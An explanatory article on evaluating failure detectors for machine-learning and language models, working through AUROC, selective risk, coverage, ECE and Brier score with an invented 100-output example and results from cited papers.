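# Evaluating failure detectors by ranking: AUROC and the failure rates of the most and least confident 20%

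## Failure detectors and the scores they produce

A failure detector gives each output of a machine-learning model a number, called the confidence score, which should be low when the output is wrong. The output may be a diagnosis for an X-ray, a transcribed word or a language model's answer to a question. Most models return an answer to any input, and the answer alone seldom shows whether it is right. A hospital that reads scans automatically can use a failure detector to accept the high-scoring readings and send the low-scoring ones to a radiologist.

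Many confidence scores are not probabilities. A score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance of being correct, and some scores have no upper limit. Evaluators can still check whether wrong outputs tend to score lower than correct ones. One common measure of this is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The failure rates among the 20% of outputs with the highest scores and the 20% with the lowest describe the two ends of the ranking. To compute any of these figures, an evaluator needs a score for each output and a record of which outputs were wrong.

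### What a detector reads

Detectors differ in how much information they use from the model. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes one design that uses only the input and filters it before it reaches the model. Such a filter works with any model, but it has no information about where that model goes wrong, and engineers typically use it only to catch inputs unlike the training data. More often, the detector runs after the model and uses its output, the probabilities behind that output, or its internal activations, which are the vectors of numbers that the model's layers compute on the way to an answer. Engineers can also train a single model to both predict and reject, with "reject" among its possible outputs.

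The signal a detector uses affects which failures it can catch, because outputs go wrong for different reasons. Hendrickx and colleagues separate ambiguity from novelty. An input is ambiguous when the classes overlap in the available measurements, or when the model is too simple for the true pattern, and in both cases more training data may not help. A novel input lies far from the training data, perhaps because a sensor broke or the world changed. A filter that measures only novelty will pass an ambiguous scan that resembles the training data.

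Large language models provide more signals for a failure detector to use. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing methods by the signal they use: the updates made by single components of the network, the hidden state (the vector that is the running sum of those updates), the probabilities of the next token, or the meanings of finished answers. Each method reduces its signal to one number per answer.

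### Failure labels and risk

A detector works without knowing the right answer, but an evaluator needs the right answer to test it. The failure label records whether an output was wrong. For a classifier, this label is easy to define. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) sets it to 1 when the predicted class differs from the true class and to 0 otherwise. If the model predicts a quantity, such as a temperature or a price, someone must first choose a tolerance, because almost no prediction is exactly right.

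Free-text answers are harder to label. Liang and colleagues give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". If the reference answer is "10 cents", an exact-match rule labels "$0.10" a failure, but a rule that compares meanings does not. They complain that papers on language models often leave the rule implicit and then compare results obtained under different rules. The choice of rule alone can make the same detector look better or worse on the same answers.

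Jaeger and colleagues object to a different substitution, the use of outlier labels in place of failure labels. Much research on out-of-distribution detection (the detection of inputs unlike the training data) has the stated goal of catching a classifier's mistakes, but tests its scores against labels that record only whether an input came from somewhere else. Suppose a classifier that tells apes from bears is shown a breed of ape that was missing from its training pictures. The picture may count as an outlier even if the classifier correctly answers "ape". If the classifier mistakes a familiar bear for an ape, it has failed on an input that isn't an outlier. Their objection seems right when the purpose is to find wrong outputs, and a figure computed from outlier labels is weak evidence of how well a score detects failures.

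Risk is the observed failure rate in a stated set of outputs, calculated as the number of outputs labeled as failures divided by the total number in the set. The base failure rate is the risk over all the outputs evaluated, before anyone uses the detector to set some aside.

### Kinds of score

The easiest confidence score to obtain is the maximum class probability, which most classifiers already compute. A neural classifier computes one raw number per class, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. The maximum class probability is the largest of the results. Its weakness is that the exponential turns a small lead in the raw numbers into a large lead in the probabilities. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports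 that when a network trained on handwritten digits was fed random noise, its average maximum probability was 91%.

Entropy uses all the class probabilities, not just the largest. It is defined as H = −Σ p log p, summed over the classes, and is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when all classes are equally probable. Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on one input, and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on another. The largest probability is 0.5 both times, but the entropy (with natural logarithms) is 0.69 for the first input and 1.04 for the second. High entropy means low confidence, so negative entropy serves as the confidence score. For a language model, the entropy can be averaged over the tokens of an answer.

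Other scores are computed from several predictions for the same input. With an image classifier, researchers switch off random units of the network at test time and repeat the prediction (Jaeger and colleagues used 50 repetitions), or they train several networks and average their outputs. With a language model, they sample several answers to one question, group the answers that mean the same thing, and measure how concentrated the groups are. If eight samples in ten agree, a simple agreement score is 0.8. But answers can agree and still be wrong, as Liang and colleagues show with a small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question.

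A user can also ask the language model to state its confidence as a percentage. This takes almost no extra computation and needs no access to the model's internals. But the stated confidence is itself generated text, and Liang and colleagues cite evidence that language models are overconfident in what they generate.

Distance scores compare an image with the training data. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) includes one called TrustScore, which treats each image as a point in the space of the network's late activations. It divides the distance to the nearest training point of any other class by the distance to the nearest training point of the predicted class. An image at distance 2 from the predicted class and 6 from the nearest other class scores 3. Another method measures the distance to the centre of each class.

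A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations to predict whether the output is right. Its main drawback is that it needs failure labels for training as well as for testing. Liang and colleagues trained probes on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answering trivia questions. A probe that used only features of the meanings of sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.871. Adding token probabilities and hidden states raised this to 0.908, so the activations held a little extra information about correctness.

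More elaborate scores do not reliably outperform simple ones. Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores on six medical imaging datasets and found that none of the advanced methods consistently beat the maximum class probability. Jaeger and colleagues tested a wider range of input changes and found that a plain softmax score performed best overall.

The maximum class probability, a stated percentage and the output of a typical probe all have the form of probabilities. The probe's output directly estimates the chance that an answer is correct. An agreement score also lies between 0 and 1, but it measures how often an answer appears among samples rather than how often it is right. Entropies and distance ratios do not have the form of probabilities. A score can have that form and still be unreliable, as the 91% on random noise shows. Calibration is whether stated probabilities match observed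 frequencies, and it needs a separate test.

### Ordering, accepting and stating a chance

The least demanding use of a score is to order outputs for review. A team with time to check fifty answers checks the fifty with the lowest scores. Only the order matters, so doubling every score, or applying any other transformation that preserves the order, doesn't change which answers the team checks. Ideally, according to Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, one output should score at or below another exactly when it is at least as likely to be wrong.

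Accepting or rejecting outputs takes one more ingredient, a threshold. The system accepts an output whose score reaches the threshold and withholds the rest, or passes them to a person. Two numbers describe the result:

- coverage = accepted outputs ÷ all outputs
- selective risk = failures among accepted outputs ÷ accepted outputs

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score orders outputs well, also lowers selective risk. Geifman and colleagues illustrate this with a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, tested on 10,000 images. Selective risk was about 0.29 when they accepted every prediction and about 0.06 when they accepted only the half with the highest maximum class probability. At that lower coverage, there were roughly 300 errors among the 5,000 accepted images and 2,600 among the 5,000 rejected ones, which a person would check.

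*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose the threshold, depending on whether the error rate or the capacity to check cases is limited. A clinic that can tolerate only a given error rate fixes the selective risk and maximises coverage. A clinic whose staff can check only a tenth of the cases fixes coverage at 90% and minimises selective risk. The first clinic needs labelled data to set its threshold, because someone has to count the failures among the accepted outputs. The second needs only the scores, and sets its threshold at the score that a tenth of the outputs fall below. In both cases the scores can be in any units. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives a procedure for the fixed-risk version that takes a labelled sample and a target risk, and picks a selection rule guaranteed with high probability to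 keep the selective risk under the target.

A score must meet a much stricter requirement to state the chance of failure than to rank cases. If a doctor tells a patient that a reading has a 5% chance of being wrong, about one in twenty such readings should be wrong. Halving every score would make the stated chances wrong without changing the ranking. Geifman and colleagues therefore treat ranking and calibration (matching scores to actual failure rates) as separate tasks, and concentrate on ranking. Jaeger and colleagues find that work on predictive uncertainty often fails to distinguish the two, and aims loosely for "meaningful confidence values".

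### From the reject option to the misclassification baseline

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer predates modern neural networks. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated recognizing printed characters blurred by wear and noise as a statistical decision. The machine could name a character or reject it, and Chow assigned a loss to each outcome and minimized the expected loss.

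In a simple case, a correct reading has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a loss of λ, which is between 0 and 1. If the most likely character has probability p, naming it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the machine should reject when p is below 1 − λ. If the loss from a rejection is a tenth of the loss from an error, the machine should name a character only when p is at least 0.9. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives this as Chow's rule. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate of the optimum system.

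Chow's analysis assumes that the designer knows the underlying probabilities, but a trained network only estimates them, sometimes very poorly. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) asked what a learner can guarantee without knowing these probabilities. They adopted the name "selective classification", formally defined coverage and risk on accepted samples, and called the relationship between them the risk-coverage trade-off.

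El-Yaniv and Wiener's main results assume an idealized setting in which one of the rules available to the learner is exactly right. The learner keeps every rule that fits the training data and answers only where all of them agree. Its answers can never be wrong, because the true rule is among those it kept. If the set of available rules is finite, the share of inputs it must reject shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. For linear classifiers, though, it must reject every input under some data distributions. El-Yaniv and Wiener also remark that thresholding a soft confidence value, which they call the commonly used heuristic, does not produce this optimal strategy. Most failure detectors today use that heuristic, so measurements are needed to justify using any one of them.

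Hendrycks and Gimpel supplied a standard way to evaluate failure detectors. They took the maximum class probability as a baseline and measured how well it separated correct from incorrect classifications on held-out test data. Accuracy was unsuitable for judging a detector because most classifications were correct. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, misclassified about 5% of test images, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been right about 95% of the time. They instead used AUROC, which needs no threshold, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

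On CIFAR-10 the baseline reached an AUROC of 93%, even though the maximum probability averaged 80% on the images the network got wrong. The maximum probability is badly misleading if read as the chance that an output is right, but it works well for ranking wrong outputs below right ones.

### Detector A

Detector A is an invented example. A model has produced 100 outputs, of which 30 are failures, so the base failure rate is 30%. The detector has scored all of them, and the table lists them in five groups of 20, from most to least confident.

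| Position in the ranking | Outputs | Failures | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–20 (most confident) | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| 21–40 | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| 41–60 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 61–80 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 81–100 (least confident) | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The table leaves out the scores themselves and the order of outputs inside each group.

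## What calibration measures and why a raw score has none

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, has an exact definition. Write y = 1 for a failure, y = 0 for a correct output, and p for the stated chance of failure. Calibration then requires, for every value of p that the detector states,

P(y = 1, given that the stated chance is p) = p

Calibration is a condition on groups of outputs. A single output is either right or wrong, so a stated 10% chance of failure can't be checked against one case. Because p is a chance of failure, it falls as confidence rises, so a 90% chance of being correct means p is 10%.

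### ECE and the Brier score

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the outputs into bins by their stated chance of failure, for example ten bins of width 0.1, and compares the average stated chance in each bin with the failure rate there. The ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ n) × |r_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, n is the total number of outputs, r_b is the observed failure rate in the bin and p_b is the average stated chance of failure. The best possible ECE is zero. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ECE depends partly on the bins. If a wide bin contains some chances that are too high and others that are too low, the errors cancel and the ECE shrinks.

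The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated chance and what happened:

Brier score = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated chance of failure and the outcome, counted as 1 for a failure and 0 for a correct output, so lower is better. A stated chance of 0.2 adds 0.64 to the sum if the output fails and 0.04 if it is correct. When many outputs share each stated chance, the score splits exactly into two parts. The first is the average squared gap between the stated chance and r, the failure rate among outputs with that stated chance, and it measures calibration. The second is the average of r(1 − r), which measures discrimination because it is small when the detector puts failures and correct outputs into different groups. A good Brier score therefore requires some calibration and some discrimination.

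These formulas give a result for any scores between 0 and 1, but that result measures the detector's calibration only if the scores were meant as probabilities.

### Scores that state no frequency

A detector might score an image by its distance from the training data. If a quarter of the images at a distance of 4 are misclassified, that doesn't make the score of 4 right or wrong, because a distance isn't an estimate of how often the classifier fails. The distance also depends on the units. Coding pixel brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 would make a plain distance between images 255 times as large without making the classifier any less reliable.

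Entropy has the same problem, although dividing it by its maximum makes it easier to mistake for a probability. Liang and colleagues define uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictions and note that it has no ground truth of its own. An evaluator can only test it as a stand-in for something else, such as correctness. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a comparison of methods for detecting false answers from language models, groups five sampled answers by meaning, computes the entropy over the groups and divides it by log 5. If four answers agree and one differs, the result is 0.31. If ten sampled answers split eight to two, the proportions and the entropy are the same, but the divisor is log 10 and the result is 0.22. Only the divisor has changed, so it is hard to see why either number should be the chance that the answer is wrong.

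A classifier trained to predict failures is a less obvious case, because its outputs look like probabilities and, under ordinary training, may be close to them. But failures are often rare, and engineers then rebalance the training data by duplicating the failures or giving them extra weight. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, did this when they trained probes to find a language model's wrong answers to mathematics problems. In one of their training sets, only 5.7% of the answers were wrong. Giving the two classes equal total weight multiplies the odds of failure by 0.943 ÷ 0.057, or about 16.5. Ideally, a classifier trained this way would output 50% for an answer with a 5.7% chance of failure and 81% for one with a 20% chance. These outputs would match the failure rates in a population where half of all answers are wrong, but the model's users won't encounter that population.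 The answers keep the same ranking, because all their odds are multiplied by the same number.

### One ranking, several calibration errors

Detector A, the invented example with 100 outputs and 30 failures, shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Suppose it measures distances, where a larger distance means less trust, and all 20 outputs in a group have the same distance: 1 in the most confident group, then 2, 4, 8 and 16. To compute an ECE, the evaluator has to rescale these distances to the range from 0 to 1. The evaluator could subtract 1 and divide by 15, or take logarithms before rescaling, which makes the steps between groups equal.

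| Position in the ranking | Failure rate | Distance | Rescaled linearly | Rescaled after logarithms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–20 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 21–40 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 41–60 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 61–80 | 0.40 | 8 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 81–100 | 0.65 | 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ECE | | | 0.12 | 0.22 |

With each group as one bin, the gaps after linear rescaling are 0.05, 0.08, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.35, and their average is 0.12. After logarithms they are 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.35, with an average of 0.22. The detector, the outputs and the failures are the same in both columns, and so is the ordering. The whole difference between 0.12 and 0.22 comes from the rescaling. (AUROC would be identical for both columns, because it depends only on the order.)

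The Brier score also depends on the choice of rescaling. Detector A scores 0.19 after linear rescaling and 0.23 after logarithmic rescaling. Predicting a 30% chance of failure for every output, without using the detector, would score 0.21. Detector A therefore looks better than no detector with linear rescaling but worse with logarithmic rescaling.

Even the linear version depends on which outputs are in the test set. If the evaluator adds one strange output at distance 101, the rescaling becomes "subtract 1 and divide by 100", and the ECE over the original 100 outputs rises from 0.12 to 0.25. The ECE also depends on the bins. With only two bins, divided at 0.5, the original 0.12 falls to 0.09, because the overstated chance in the fourth group partly cancels the understated ones in the first three.

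An evaluator could also make the ECE very small. Dividing each distance d by d + 10 gives 0.09, 0.17, 0.29, 0.44 and 0.62, for an ECE of 0.03, but the 10 was chosen by looking at the failure rates. Fitting a formula to labelled outputs is a legitimate way to produce probabilities if the formula is then tested on new outputs, but the good calibration is a property of the fitted formula, not of the distance.

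### ECE computed on normalised scores

Some researchers report ECE for scores of this kind. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) computed entropies from a language model's answers to paraphrased questions, from its repeated answers to the same question, and from the answers of several retrained copies. ECE needs a number between 0 and 1, so they first applied a "monotonic normalization", which they don't describe further.

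On trivia questions put to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the entropy over repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.731 and an ECE of 0.364, while the entropy over paraphrases had an AUROC of 0.705 and an ECE of 0.340. The entropy over repeated answers therefore ranked better but had the worse ECE. A different monotonic normalisation could have changed either ECE without changing the AUROCs, so the 0.024 difference in ECE is no reason to prefer one entropy to the other.

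In the same paper, Taparia and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the model is often underconfident and that its confidence is least trustworthy when it should appear most certain. This conclusion also seems to rest on the normalisation. They divided the trivia questions into nine cells by whether the paraphrase entropy and the repeated-answer entropy were low, middling or high. Where both were low, 17% of answers were wrong and the ECE was 0.635. Where both were high, 83% were wrong and the ECE was 0.125.

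Under the ECE formula, a failure rate of 0.17 and an ECE of 0.635 can occur together only if the normalisation gave the answers in that cell, which had the least entropy, an average chance of failure of at least 0.46. A normalisation that gave them values around 0.17 would have kept the order and could have made the ECE in that cell very small, so the underconfidence may well be a product of the scale. Answers with low entropy did fail much less often than answers with high entropy, which is a finding about ranking.

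An ECE on a normalised score can still be useful to developers who plan to show users that exact number as a percentage, because it measures how far the display would mislead them. For this purpose, the developers need to publish the formula and fix it before they look at the test labels. On a set of school mathematics problems, Taparia and colleagues report ECEs between 0.81 and 0.93, a strong reason not to print those normalised entropies next to answers as chances of failure. Whether the entropies are useful for sorting a review queue should be judged by their AUROCs instead, which are poor on the same problems, ranging from 0.334 to 0.598.

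### Calibrated but useless, informative but miscalibrated

The simplest calibrated forecast gives every output the base failure rate, which is 30% for detector A's outputs. All the outputs then fall into one bin, where the forecast and the failure rate are both 30%, so the ECE is zero. However, the forecast would not help a review team decide which outputs to check first. Its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random ordering.

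Subramani and colleagues compare several forecasters for a model that is right half the time. One gives every output a 50% chance of being correct. Another gives 100% to every correct output and 0% to every wrong one. Both have an ECE of zero, even though only the second separates correct outputs from wrong ones. A third forecaster gives 75% to every correct output and 25% to every wrong one. It also separates them perfectly, so anyone who accepted only outputs above 50% would never make a mistake, yet its ECE is 0.25. Numbers drawn at random between 25% and 75% would get a better ECE, about 0.125.

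Real detectors show a milder version of the same pattern. Cherif tested six detection methods on 600 answers from four small language models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters).

| Method in *HalluScan* | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Self-evaluation (the model rates its own answer) | 0.688 | 0.390 |
| Self-consistency (agreement among sampled answers) | 0.638 | 0.372 |
| Entailment (a second model checks support in the source) | 0.584 | 0.368 |
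| Semantic entropy (entropy over groups of meanings) | 0.527 | 0.083 |
| Judge (a language model checks each claim) | 0.510 | 0.392 |
| Retrieval (a check against retrieved documents) | 0.454 | 0.510 |

Semantic entropy has by far the lowest ECE, but its AUROC is barely better than chance. Self-evaluation ranks the answers best and has an ECE of 0.390.

An informative score can have a large ECE, as self-consistency does. Cherif sorted the answers by this score and split them into eight equal groups. In the least confident group, the average failure score was 0.43 and 73% of the answers were false. In the most confident group, the average was 0.07 and 36% were false. Both averages are too low by about the same amount, so adding 0.3 to every score would nearly close the two gaps without changing the ranking. The groups in between are noisier. There was little reason to expect the amount of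 disagreement among samples to match the rate of false answers.

Semantic entropy's low ECE of 0.083 is less impressive than it looks, because about 56% of all the answers were false and a constant forecast of 0.56 would have had an even lower ECE. An ECE can never be smaller than the gap between the average score and the overall failure rate, so an ECE of 0.083 means the average score was within 0.083 of about 0.56.

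There is also a problem with how Cherif obtained the 0.083. Correct answers varied more than false ones on these models, so higher entropy indicated a correct answer. Cherif therefore replaced each score s with 1 − s and writes that the change has no effect on calibration. This is doubtful, because the flip turns a stated chance of error of 0.31 into 0.69, and if 60% of such answers are false, the gap shrinks from 0.29 to 0.09. Cherif also used the labels to choose the direction of the scores. The result is still a fair example of a low ECE alongside near-random ordering, but it is weak evidence that semantic entropy is calibrated.

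Cherif correctly concludes from the table that calibration and discrimination are distinct properties. But Liang and colleagues find that papers on language models often report ranking results as if they were calibration results.

### Why some authors report only a ranking

Gulati and Wunder explain in a short part of their appendix why they report no calibration metric. All of their results depend only on the order of the scores, because they compare detectors by which wrong answers fall within a fixed review budget. They add that their rebalanced training shifted the scale of the probe's outputs and that they did not correct this afterwards. An ECE or a Brier score would treat those outputs as probabilities, which is not justified by the way they were produced. Leaving out these metrics seems right for the question they ask. They also say that calibration may matter for other policies,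 and that anyone who needs a probability would have to add a calibration stage and validate it separately.

Altman (2026), in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, makes a broader case for ranks. The study's detector looks for a rare heart abnormality in electrocardiograms, not for another model's mistakes, but the choice between a rank and a probability is the same. Only 142 of 66,951 recordings (0.21%) carried the diagnosis. The system reports each new recording's percentile within a fixed set of earlier scores. A recording at the 99th percentile scored higher than 99% of that set, but its percentile does not directly measure the chance of disease.

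One of Altman's reasons is that with such a rare condition, the probabilities would be tiny even for suspicious recordings, and a doctor who saw a single-digit percentage might dismiss a case that needed review. Altman's results support this argument only in part. At the "High" level, the system flagged two recordings per thousand, and about 76% of those had the diagnosis, so a calibrated probability for many of them would not be small. The argument fits the "Low" level better, where the system flagged about 100 recordings per thousand to find 93% of the cases, and only 2% of the flagged recordings had the diagnosis.

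The other reason is that base rates differ between hospitals. The diagnosis was twice as common in one of Altman's two collections as in the other, at 0.32% against 0.16%. If the scores of sick and healthy patients are otherwise distributed alike, halving the base rate roughly halves the odds of disease at every score, so a score that corresponds to a 50% chance of disease at the higher-rate site corresponds to about 33% at the other. Altman also cites a screening programme covering 3.57 million recordings, in which the stated probabilities overestimated risk but confirmed cases still clustered in the highest-risk group. This is good evidence that a ranking can be informative even when the probabilities are wrong. Reporting a rank avoids printing a wrong probability beside each recording, but the share of flagged recordings that come from patients with the disease also depends on the base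 rate, and Altman accepts that each site must measure that share again.

*SafeRestore* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses its scores only for ranking and attaches a frequency to the decisions based on them. The system is for factory inspection, where software may sharpen or clean an image before a defect detector examines it. This processing can erase a defect or make a defect-free area look defective. The system scores the original image and five processed versions for both risks, picks the version with the lowest worst-case score, and either returns it automatically or sends the case for review. The scores come from classifiers trained with balanced classes.

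They choose a threshold on one set of images and then count the failures among accepted images in a separate set. From these counts they compute an upper limit on the rate of each kind of failure, allowing for sample size. The policy passes only if both limits are at or below 15%. In their main experiment it passed in only one of five training runs. Although they decline to call their scores probabilities, they can still put their system through a demanding test of failure rates.

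### Whether leaving out calibration lets a detector off lightly

A serious objection is that people who use a model's output often want to know how likely it is to be wrong, and a detector that gives only a ranking does not tell them. Cherif writes that decision-makers need to trust that a score of 0.8 means a probability of 80%. If authors can avoid a calibration test by declaring that their score is not a probability, they can avoid providing what users care about most.

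Subramani and colleagues show why a user needs a calibrated probability to decide whether to accept an output. Let B be the benefit of using a correct output instead of withholding it, and H the harm avoided by withholding a wrong one. A user should accept an output only if its chance of being correct is above H ÷ (B + H). If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If the harm is nine times the benefit, as it might be for a system that trades shares on its own, the threshold is 0.9. A score that only ranks outputs can't be compared with this threshold, because it doesn't give the chance that an output is correct.

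Failure counts can meet part of this need. In detector A's most confident group, 95% of the outputs were correct, and in the next four groups 85%, 75%, 60% and 35% were. A user with a threshold of 0.9 can accept only the first group, and a user with a threshold of 0.5 can accept the first four. Neither has to treat a distance as a probability. But both have to assume that new outputs resemble the ones in the evaluation, and they have to give every output in a group the same chance of being correct, even if some are clearly riskier than others.

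The counts are not enough for someone who needs the chance that a particular output is wrong, such as a doctor who wants to combine a detector's warning with a patient's other test results. That person needs a calibrated probability, and the objection is correct that a good ranking is no substitute. But computing an ECE on the raw score would not supply one. For detector A, the ECE would be 0.12 or 0.22, depending on how the score was rescaled. Someone has to fit probabilities to labelled outputs first, and the ECE or the Brier score can then meaningfully test them.

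The exemption also depends on how developers present the score. A maximum class probability or a language model's stated confidence often reaches users as a percentage. A developer who prints "91% confident" beside an answer is claiming that about 91% of such answers are right, so the score should be tested for calibration even if the developer meant it only for ranking.

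## AUROC as the chance that a failure gets the lower score

AUROC can be computed as the area under a curve or by counting pairs of outputs. The curve shows which outputs a system would accept at each threshold. Counting pairs makes it clear why the area equals the chance that a random correct output scores higher than a random failure. Both methods need at least one failure and one correct output.

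### The ROC curve, threshold by threshold

Start with a threshold above every score, so that the system accepts nothing, and lower it one distinct score at a time. At each step, record two shares:

- share of correct outputs accepted = accepted correct outputs ÷ all correct outputs
- share of failures accepted = accepted failures ÷ all failures

The ROC curve plots the share of correct outputs accepted (vertical axis) against the share of failures accepted (horizontal axis). It runs from the bottom left corner, where the system accepts nothing, to the top right, where it accepts everything. If every correct output scores above every failure, the curve goes up the left edge and then along the top, and the area under it is 1. If the system accepts the same share of failures as of correct outputs at every score threshold, the curve is the diagonal and the area is 0.5.

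Jaeger and colleagues use this convention, with a correct output as the "positive" case. Other authors treat failures as positive and use a score that rises with risk, which gives the same area.

If all 20 outputs in each of detector A's groups have the same score, the curve consists of five straight line segments.

| Outputs accepted | Share of correct outputs accepted | Share of failures accepted | Area added (in units of 1/2,100) |
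|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–20 | 0.271 | 0.033 | 9.5 |
| 1–40 | 0.514 | 0.133 | 82.5 |
| 1–60 | 0.729 | 0.300 | 217.5 |
| 1–80 | 0.900 | 0.567 | 456 |
| 1–100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 864.5 |
| Total | | | 1,630 |

Each row adds a vertical strip under the curve. For example, accepting outputs 61–80 lets in 8 of the 30 failures, so the strip is 8/30 wide. Its height rises from 51/70 to 63/70, averaging 57/70, so its area is (8 × 57) ÷ (30 × 70), or 456/2,100. The areas of the five strips add up to 1,630/2,100, or 0.776.

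### Counting pairs

The pairwise formula needs no curve. Pair every failure with every correct output and count:

AUROC = (pairs where the correct output scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Statisticians call this the Mann–Whitney statistic. Detector A has 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs of one failure and one correct output. The correct output scores higher in 1,464 of them, the two outputs tie in 332, and the failure scores higher in 304. Counting each tie as one half gives 1,464 + 166 = 1,630, and dividing that by 2,100 gives the same AUROC as before, 0.776.

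The strip for outputs 61–80 shows why the two methods agree. Its area came from 8 × 57, where 8 is the number of failures in the group and 57 is the 51 correct outputs in higher groups plus half of the 12 in the same group. The strip therefore counts, for each of those failures, the correct outputs that score higher plus half of those that tie. Every failure belongs to exactly one strip, so adding the strips counts every pair once. The same argument works for any detector.

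Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, points out that tied scores have no natural order, which leaves the curve ambiguous. He resolves this by drawing a single diagonal segment for each tie. Detector A's AUROC would be 0.855 if the correct outputs came first within every tied group, and 0.697 if the failures did. The diagonals give the midpoint. Software that breaks ties by row order could report anything between those limits.

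### Changes of scale

Applying a strictly increasing function g to every score leaves AUROC unchanged. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a short proof. If a correct output scores a and a failure scores b, then g(a) > g(b) exactly when a > b, and g(a) = g(b) exactly when a = b. Each pair therefore contributes the same 1, ½ or 0 before and after rescaling, so the total is the same. This is why detector A could have the same AUROC after two rescalings that gave it different ECEs.

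The proof fails if the function maps different scores to the same value. Suppose a product built on detector A shows users only "high" for the 60 most confident outputs and "low" for the other 40. Many pairs that the detector ordered correctly become ties, and AUROC falls from 0.776 to 0.714. If the product shows "high" for the top 80 instead, AUROC falls to 0.667. In a small dataset, a single tie can noticeably change AUROC. *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) gives an example with two cases of one class and three of the other, in perfect order. Lowering one score from 0.8 to 0.7, so that it ties with a case of the other class, reduces AUROC from 1 to 11/12.

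Merging scores can also raise AUROC, because a pair in the wrong order counts 0 and a tied pair counts ½. Whether it raises or lowers AUROC depends on how well those scores had ranked failures below successes.

Distinct scores can merge by accident. The logistic function, which turns a raw score into a number between 0 and 1, is mathematically strictly increasing, but in single-precision arithmetic it returns exactly 1 for raw scores of both 20 and 30. An evaluator who has the raw scores should compute AUROC from them.

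### Values of 0.5 and below

An AUROC of 0.5 means that a random failure is as likely to score above a random correct output as below it. Song and colleagues' method scores how likely a language model's answer to a mathematics problem is to be right as the model writes its solution. On a set of hard competition problems, the method's AUROC was 0.500 after the first 5% of the solution, 0.586 after a quarter, 0.733 after three quarters and 0.786 at the end. The first 5% apparently gave the method almost no usable evidence about whether the final answer would be right.

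A score can have an AUROC of 0.5 and still contain information, because AUROC measures only whether higher scores go with correct outputs. Suppose there are 70 correct outputs and 30 failures, with half of the correct outputs at the top of the ranking, all of the failures in the middle and the other correct outputs at the bottom. Each failure scores lower than half of the correct outputs and higher than the other half, so AUROC is exactly 0.5. But comparing the scores with the labels would show that the failures are all in the middle of the range. Hand also draws a curve with an area of 0.5 on which some thresholds do better than chance.

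An AUROC below 0.5 means that failures tend to get higher scores than successes. Reversing the scores flips the order of every pair and leaves ties unchanged, so an AUROC of a becomes 1 − a. Detector A with its scores reversed would have an AUROC of 0.224. If the AUROC is well below 0.5, a developer can therefore get a useful detector by reversing the scores, but should choose the direction on one set of labelled outputs and measure AUROC on another. A value just below 0.5 may only reflect a small sample.

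### Confidence that is nearly always 99%

If a share q of all pairs are tied, AUROC can't be higher than 1 − q/2, even when the detector orders every other pair correctly. Suppose 90% of a language model's correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones have a stated confidence of 99%. Then 81% of the pairs are tied, and the best possible AUROC is 0.595.

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) report the stated confidence of Apple's on-device language model, which has about 3 billion parameters. When the model answered in free text, its confidence averaged about 99%. The AUROC of that confidence was 0.529 on trivia questions and 0.519 on school mathematics problems. For the trivia questions, this means that a user given one right and one wrong answer would pick the right one about 53% of the time by choosing the answer with higher confidence and tossing a coin for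 ties.

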